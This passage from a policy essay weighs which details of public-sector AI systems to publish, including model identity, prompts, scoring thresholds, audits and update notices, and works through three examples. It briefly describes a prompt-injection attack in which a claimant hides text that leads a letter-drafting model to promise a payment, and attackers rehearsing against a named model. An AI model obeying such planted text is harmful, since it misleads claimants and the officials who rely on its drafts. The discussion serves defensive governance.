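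In 2010 the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, writing about search engines and internet providers, proposed a middle course called "qualified transparency", in which a trusted body sees what the public does not. P2P Foundation's *Search engine secrecy and the public sphere* compares this to the American court that reviews secret surveillance. According to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), some critics, including Rotterdam's Court of Auditors, would similarly prefer algorithm registers to inform oversight authorities and watchdogs rather than citizens, because these bodies can make better use of the details. That is a good reason to write records with experts in mind, but not to hide them from everyone else, since watchdogs can read public records too.

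Britain's register follows a fourth approach, which is to disclose by default and give reasons for any exemptions. This also helps readers officials didn't anticipate, such as a lawyer who notices the same mistake in letters from two offices. The weakness is that departments judge their own exemptions.

These proposals can be combined. Disclosure by default suits most items. Trusted inspectors can examine the exceptions and use commitments to confirm that they are seeing the real rules. Publishing the full code makes most sense for programs like Spain's BOSCO, which only apply the law.

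### Lists of software components

Security specialists have already had a similar argument about the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a program's components. When someone finds a flaw in a common component, an organisation with these lists can search them to see where it is exposed. *SBOM Myths vs. Facts* (2021), which came out of discussions convened by NTIA, an American government agency, says this takes minutes or hours instead of days or weeks.

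The component list usually goes to the buyer, not the public. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) lets market regulators demand a product's list when they need it to check compliance, but does not require manufacturers to publish it. American policy has become looser. DFRLab's *Why Do SBOM Haters Hate?* (2023) recounts how an industry lobby group wrote to the White House budget office in November 2022 to criticise a plan for the government to collect the lists. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, the office's director, Vought (2026), withdrew the previous administration's software security rules as "unproven and burdensome". Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software, but they can choose whether to require component lists from suppliers.

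Critics say that these lists help attackers. In Dark Reading's *Cyberattack Gold* (2024), Larry Pesce, who spent 20 years testing systems by attacking them, says that an attacker could search a collection of lists for a known flaw and find vulnerable products without sending any data to the target. *Response to Software Bill of Materials Elements* adds a version of the mosaic argument, that many lists together reveal which components different products share. NTIA concedes that attackers can use the lists but says they don't need to, because their tools already let them identify components more easily than defenders can. Neither side offers measurements. Pesce expects secrecy to fail because someone will leak the lists or generate new ones from the software, and he advises defenders to search them before attackers do.

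The argument that disclosure gives attackers a map is stronger for component lists than for model names. A full list may give the exact versions of hundreds of components, some with catalogued flaws and ready-made attacks, while a model's name identifies only one component.

When a benefits agency buys a faulty model, the claimants suffer too, and a list that goes only to the agency does not help them. Defenders of secrecy can point out that even supporters of these lists do not insist on publishing them, but the buyer of ordinary software is usually the one who suffers from a flaw and can act on a warning.

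In 2025 and 2026 security agencies extended the idea to AI. *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2025) set out the concept, and the group then agreed on a voluntary set of minimum contents (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The list should give each model's name, version, producer, date of last update and a hash of the model file. It can name several producers, for example when one company trained a model and another adapted it, which would avoid the confusion over suppliers in the British register. It also covers training data, data flows and security controls, including defences against prompt injection. The group considered adding how much a system may decide by itself, but left this out because countries may regulate it differently.

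An agency could copy the model entries from such a list into its public register and keep the security entries private. It would then have one document to maintain, and the public register would be less likely to become outdated.

### Publishing by default and justifying exceptions

A public body should publish the supplier, name and version of every model it uses in work that affects the public, unless it can justify an exception. Someone who discovers a fault in a model can then warn the public body and help find the affected decisions. Governments would also be meeting a standard they set for others. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* reports that governments increasingly adopt transparency requirements for AI without applying the same standards to their own use of it.

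Opponents can object that this rule would disclose model names even where secrecy works best, as with internal tools and very resistant models. This objection supports allowing exceptions, but it only weakly supports making secrecy the default for chatbots and letters too.

To justify an exception, the agency should describe a specific harm: who would use the information, what they would do with it, and why they could not do it as well without it. In terms of the earlier formula, the agency must show that attackers probably don't already know the information and that knowing it would help them succeed.

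An agency doesn't have to wait for a fraud to test whether disclosing a model's name helps attackers. It can run the comparison that the attack competitions left out, in which only half of the testers know the name. If 30 of 200 attacks succeed in the informed group and 10 of 200 in the other, the agency has a good case for secrecy, but it has no case if the figures are 12 and 11. To withhold a scoring formula, it could instead cite published evidence such as Colombia's. A small agency that cannot afford a test could use results from a larger one that runs a similar tool.

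The agency should decide separately for each item whether to publish it, show it only to auditors or withhold it. Otherwise one sensitive threshold can keep a whole assessment secret, as nearly happened with the British welfare department's documents. Reviewing items separately has a serious weakness, known as the mosaic effect, because an official may approve five items that are harmless alone but together expose the system. The agency should therefore keep a list of what it has already released, and give testers the complete draft record before publishing it. If the combined information helps them attack the system, the agency can remove the item that contributes most to the attack and least to accountability.

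### Audits, time limits and notice

Someone outside the agency should inspect whatever it withholds from the public. Otherwise, the items that can harm claimants most, such as fraud indicators, would get the least scrutiny.

But a bad audit may be worse than none. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that inadequate audits can obscure problems and even excuse the harms they are supposed to reduce. Kroll and colleagues write that testing a system only by comparing its inputs with its outputs is the weakest way to understand it. Auditors should therefore see the design, choose their own tests and publish their conclusions, along with a list of anything they could not examine. One member of the audit team should be assigned to argue for disclosure. Nobody had that role when Britain's Information Commissioner first inspected the welfare department's documents.

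Permission to withhold an item should expire, perhaps after twelve months, unless the agency provides fresh evidence that withholding is still justified. A model's name is usually less useful to attackers once the agency has replaced the model. If the replacement is a close successor, the agency could ask for an extension, since the two models may share weaknesses.

Agencies may renew every exception without reconsidering it. Kroll and his co-authors note that it is debatable how often expiry dates lead to real reconsideration. The auditor, not the official who asked for secrecy, should therefore decide on renewals. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* proposes a similar review of whole systems after about three years, which could lead to their abolition. Three years is too long to wait before reviewing whether a model's name should stay secret, since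 an agency may have changed models several times by then.

People should learn that an AI system took part in their case without having to search a register. A decision letter could explain in one sentence what the system did and link to its dated record. It should also give the reasons for the decision and explain how to appeal. The main difficulty is that a notice could prompt a suspect in a fraud investigation to destroy evidence. To avoid this, the agency can tell all claimants in advance that it may use a score to select them for a check, then tell those it selected once the check is over. Experiments on admitting to AI use suggest that notices may also reduce trust, but people's claim to know how an office handled their case is more important than the office's interest in being trusted.

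Suppliers should have to report changes of model, because agencies can't disclose changes they don't know about. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in 13 other countries, calls for a new component list with every software update. But it acknowledges that online services change so often that a list for every change could overwhelm both supplier and customer. To limit the burden, a contract could require advance notice only when the supplier changes the model or its version, and an automatic log of smaller changes. Resellers should have to pass these notices on, and agencies can check the notices with the cheap statistical tests that exposed discrepancies in rented Llama models.

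Some suppliers will not know the answer or will refuse to give it. CISA advises marking missing information as either unknown or withheld, and doing so would improve any register.

### How exact the version should be, and how soon to publish it

Because a fault may affect one build of a model and not the next, the record should name the exact build if the supplier provides an identifier. GOV.UK Chat's record does this.

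Knowing the exact version also helps attackers choose which model to practise on, as the gap between two successive Google models in the attack competition suggests. An agency with evidence of such a risk could publish the supplier and model family immediately, and the exact build after replacing it. It should still log the build with every decision, so that a court or auditor can find out which build produced a particular letter.

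For a public chatbot, the agency should publish a change on the day it happens, because keeping it secret would achieve almost nothing. For internal tools, a 30-day delay would give staff time to find and repair weaknesses in the new setup first. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* describes a similar delay for reports of software flaws.

Updating the record once a year is too slow. If an agency changes its model every six months, a yearly update leaves the record correct at most half the time. Updating it 30 days after each change would keep it correct about five-sixths of the time. The agency should also keep old entries with their start and end dates, because people often challenge decisions months after receiving them.

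### A benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency uses a commercial language model to draft letters, which an official checks and signs. The agency has also built a program that scores claims from 0 to 100. Claims above 70 go to an investigator, along with a small random sample of the others. In the table, "audit only" means outside auditors see the item but the public does not. "Withhold" means even auditors do not see the item, although they check how the agency protects it.

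| Item | Model that drafts letters | Score that selects claims for checks |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Publish: claimants cannot ask about a system they have never heard of | Publish: the agency can announce checks without revealing what triggers them |
| Purpose and role | Publish: readers learn that an official signs each letter | Publish: readers learn that a high score leads to a check, not a refusal |
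| Model identity | Publish: outsiders can report faults in that version | Publish the developer, technique and version: these do not reveal the rule |
| Tests and impact assessments | Publish: the error rate shows how carefully to read a letter | Publish error rates for different groups; audit only for results that reveal indicators |
| Data sources | Publish: claimants can check the facts used | Publish broad categories; audit only for exact indicators, which people could falsify |
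| Instructions and thresholds | Publish the prompt: it does not decide who gets paid | Audit only: people could adjust their answers to stay below 70 |
| Code and weights | Publish the agency's own code; the supplier holds the model's weights | Audit only: they contain the scoring rule |
| Security controls | Publish a general description; audit only for filters and unrepaired weaknesses; withhold passwords | The same, and withhold the random sample until the checks are complete |
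| Case logs | Audit only, but give each claimant her own: they contain private data | Audit only, but give each claimant the reasons for her check once it is over |

Publishing the letter tool's prompt is the most debatable choice. A claimant could use the prompt to write hidden text that makes the model promise him a payment, but the official should notice the promise before signing the letter, and the tool cannot pay anyone. If the agency later let the tool approve payments, a successful attack would cost much more, so only auditors should then see the prompt, unless tests showed that knowing it did not help attackers.

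Keeping the scoring rule secret protects the checks, but it also prevents a claimant from telling whether her score is fair. The audit therefore has to examine errors for different groups, and the agency should publish a commitment to the rule so that it cannot show inspectors a more lenient version than the one it uses. Claimants also need a specific reason, such as "Your declared rent differs from your landlord's record", rather than just a score, so that they can correct mistakes.

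Suppose researchers find in June that the letter model sometimes leaves out the deadline for appeals. The register shows the agency used that version from 3 March to 9 June. A legal advice centre can ask clients for letters from those dates and help anyone who missed the deadline. If the agency had kept the model's name secret, those people would have had to rely on the agency to notice the report, search its files and contact them.

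### An intelligence service and a town council

An intelligence service has better-equipped opponents than the benefits agency and more to lose from each successful attack. A foreign government could spend months practising attacks on a named model, and the purpose of a system may reveal whom the service is watching. The service should therefore usually disclose the models behind its operational systems only to auditors. The case for publishing the name of the model behind a personnel chatbot is almost as strong as it is for the benefits agency, provided the chatbot has no connection to secret data.

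Systems kept more secret need stronger inspection. In 2024, while the Biden administration was preparing rules for AI in national security, Just Security, an online law journal, published a proposal for detailed internal inventories. Senior authorities would check whether each system belonged in the national security category. Agencies would have to review secret documents for possible release and write public summaries of any that redaction would make unintelligible. They would also report yearly on error rates and on how systems affected people's rights.

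The proposal cites evidence that partial disclosure is possible. The US government already publishes opinions of its surveillance court, sometimes including operational details, and the FBI has published privacy assessments of its face-recognition programs. But the FBI's published assessment of its system for handling tips from the public did not mention that it uses AI to score them, even though disclosing this would have helped an enemy very little.

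A small town council has few secrets, but also few staff and little power over suppliers. Suppose it has 15 office workers and buys one AI product to draft letters about hardship grants. It should still publish the model's identity, which takes minutes if the supplier provides it. It could not afford its own audit, but it and neighbouring councils could share an inspector and write the same reporting duties into a joint contract.

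If only four people applied to the council for a grant last year, a published error rate might reveal who received a wrong decision. To protect applicants' privacy, the council should pool its test results with those of other councils that use the same product.

| Item | Benefits agency's letter model | Intelligence service's operational system | Town council's letter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use and purpose | Publish | Publish general categories and legal rules; audit only for individual systems | Publish |
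| Model identity | Publish | Audit only, with regular review | Publish, or state that it is unknown |
| Test results | Publish | Publish a summary; audit only for the rest | Publish pooled results |
| Data sources and prompt | Publish | Audit only | Publish what the supplier provides; mark the rest unknown or withheld |
| Case logs | Audit only, but give each claimant her own | Audit only; an inspector handles complaints | Audit only, but give each applicant her own |

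Some people will never learn that an intelligence service's AI system flagged them, so they cannot complain. Inspectors would therefore have to select cases themselves, including cases in which the service took no action.
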